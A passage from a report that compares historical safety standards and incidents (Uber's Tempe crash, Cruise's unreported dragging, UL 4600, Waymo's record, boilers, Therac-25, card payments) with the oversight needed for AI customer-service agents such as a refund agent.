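On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Its software didn't allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber had disabled the car's original emergency braking while its own software was driving. It relied on a safety driver to catch the software's mistakes but did too little to ensure that she stayed alert, and she was looking at her phone. The board put most of the blame on the driver's inattention, but it also criticised Uber's risk assessment, its supervision of drivers and Arizona's weak oversight.

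In April 2020 the standards organisation UL published UL 4600, a standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision. To conform, a developer must write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough for its intended use. The standard also calls for independent assessment and for updates as the vehicle changes. It sets no minimum level of driving performance and is voluntary in the United States. This flexibility suits a new technology, but two developers could conform with very different safety cases.

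The following year the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, ordered companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving. A crash in San Francisco showed the limits of relying on a company's own account. On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car hit her, stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. Cruise's staff knew about the dragging when they met regulators the next day, but the company's first report to NHTSA left it out.

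A law firm hired by Cruise found that staff had intended to disclose the dragging by showing regulators a video. Connection problems disrupted the video in some meetings, and nobody told the regulators what they had missed. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month. Cruise later paid a $1.5 million civil penalty and admitted in a criminal case that it had submitted a false report. This is another reason for the retailer's contract to secure the original records after an incident.

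The safety record since then is encouraging but incomplete. Waymo, which runs the largest US driverless taxi service, compared its cars' crashes over 56.7 million miles, up to January 2025, with those of human drivers. It found that its cars had about 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries. The study is the company's own, but outsiders can check part of the comparison against the mandatory crash reports.

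That distance was too short to show whether the cars cause fewer deaths. American drivers have about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so human drivers would be expected to have about 0.7 deaths over that distance. By the 3/*n* rule used earlier for test conversations, a fleet would need to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is lower than that of human drivers.

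A good average can also hide a specific fault. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because cars had driven past stopped school buses. Austin's school district had reported more violations after an earlier update meant to fix the problem. The following month, a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries, and NHTSA opened an investigation.

### The historical cases compared

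| Technology | Years from wide use to a common standard | Trigger | Who paid for checks | What reduced harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger steamboats | 45 (1807–1852) | Repeated explosions | Owners, through a fixed fee; inspectors drew a government salary | Probably pressure tests, salaried inspectors and better pumps |
| Factory boilers | At least 49 (1866–1915) | Brockton explosion, 1905 | Owners, largely through insurance | Inspection, better steel and welding; separate effects unknown |
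| Medicines | About 3 for sulfa drugs (mid-1930s–1938) | Sulfanilamide poisonings, 1937 | Manufacturers paid for tests, government for reviewers | Safety review before sale, as with thalidomide |
| Aircraft | None; rules began in 1926, when airlines were small | Frequent crashes | Government, and manufacturers for delegated checks | Certification, engines, navigation and training; separate effects unknown |
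| Recombinant DNA | None; rules came six years before the first medicine | Scientists' own concerns | Largely research institutions | Unknown; the danger may have been small |
| Medical software | 24 (1982–2006) | Failures such as the Therac-25 overdoses | Manufacturers | For the Therac-25, independent hardware safeguards |
| Online card payments | About 10 (mid-1990s–2004) | Card theft and conflicting rules | Merchants and processors | Chip cards in British shops; the effect of PCI DSS is unclear |
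| Cloud services | About 5 (2006–2011) | Misuse of SAS 70 | Vendors | Unknown |
| Driverless cars | None; UL 4600 preceded large-scale service | Concern about test vehicles, including the Tempe death | Developers | Fewer injuries at Waymo; the effect of UL 4600 is unknown |

The intervals depend heavily on the starting date. AECL and a French company began work on the Therac-6's software in 1972, and counting from then would lengthen medical software's time without a common standard from 24 years to 34. The table is therefore no basis for predicting when agents will have a common standard.

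Companies paid for much of the checking in almost every industry, including those with good safety records, so payment alone doesn't explain the results. The Therac-20's circuits and the chip cards are more instructive because they limited the harm even when an inspector had missed a fault.

### How agents differ

Agents can change much faster than any of these products. The card council revised its standard every two years, while a model developer can replace the model behind thousands of agents overnight. Yearly inspections suited boilers, which rust slowly, but agents also need the event-triggered reviews that Brundage and colleagues propose.

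Agents also have hostile users. Someone trying to extract refunds will look for whatever the testers missed, whereas rust forms in a boiler regardless of what the inspector checked. Card payments are the best precedent for this problem, because thieves kept changing their methods while companies followed a fixed list of requirements.

A rare fault matters sooner when many copies of the software are in use. The six known Therac-25 overdoses involved a fleet of only 11 machines. If 300 retailers each used the refund agent for 200,000 conversations a month, a fault that occurred once in a million conversations would appear about 60 times a month. Unlike boilers, which each corroded differently, identical copies can share a fault that a test of one copy reveals, as long as the retailers use the same settings.

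Agents are much easier to recall than radiation machines. AECL's quality manager said changes planned after the Tyler accidents would have prevented the second Yakima overdose, but nine months later nobody had installed them. A vendor that hosts its agent can correct every copy within hours or switch off the refund tool in minutes. It can't take back an email that has already revealed a customer's address, and it may be unable to restore last week's version if the developer has withdrawn the old model. The retailer should therefore practise switching the agent off before launch, and keep enough trained staff to handle refunds while it is off.
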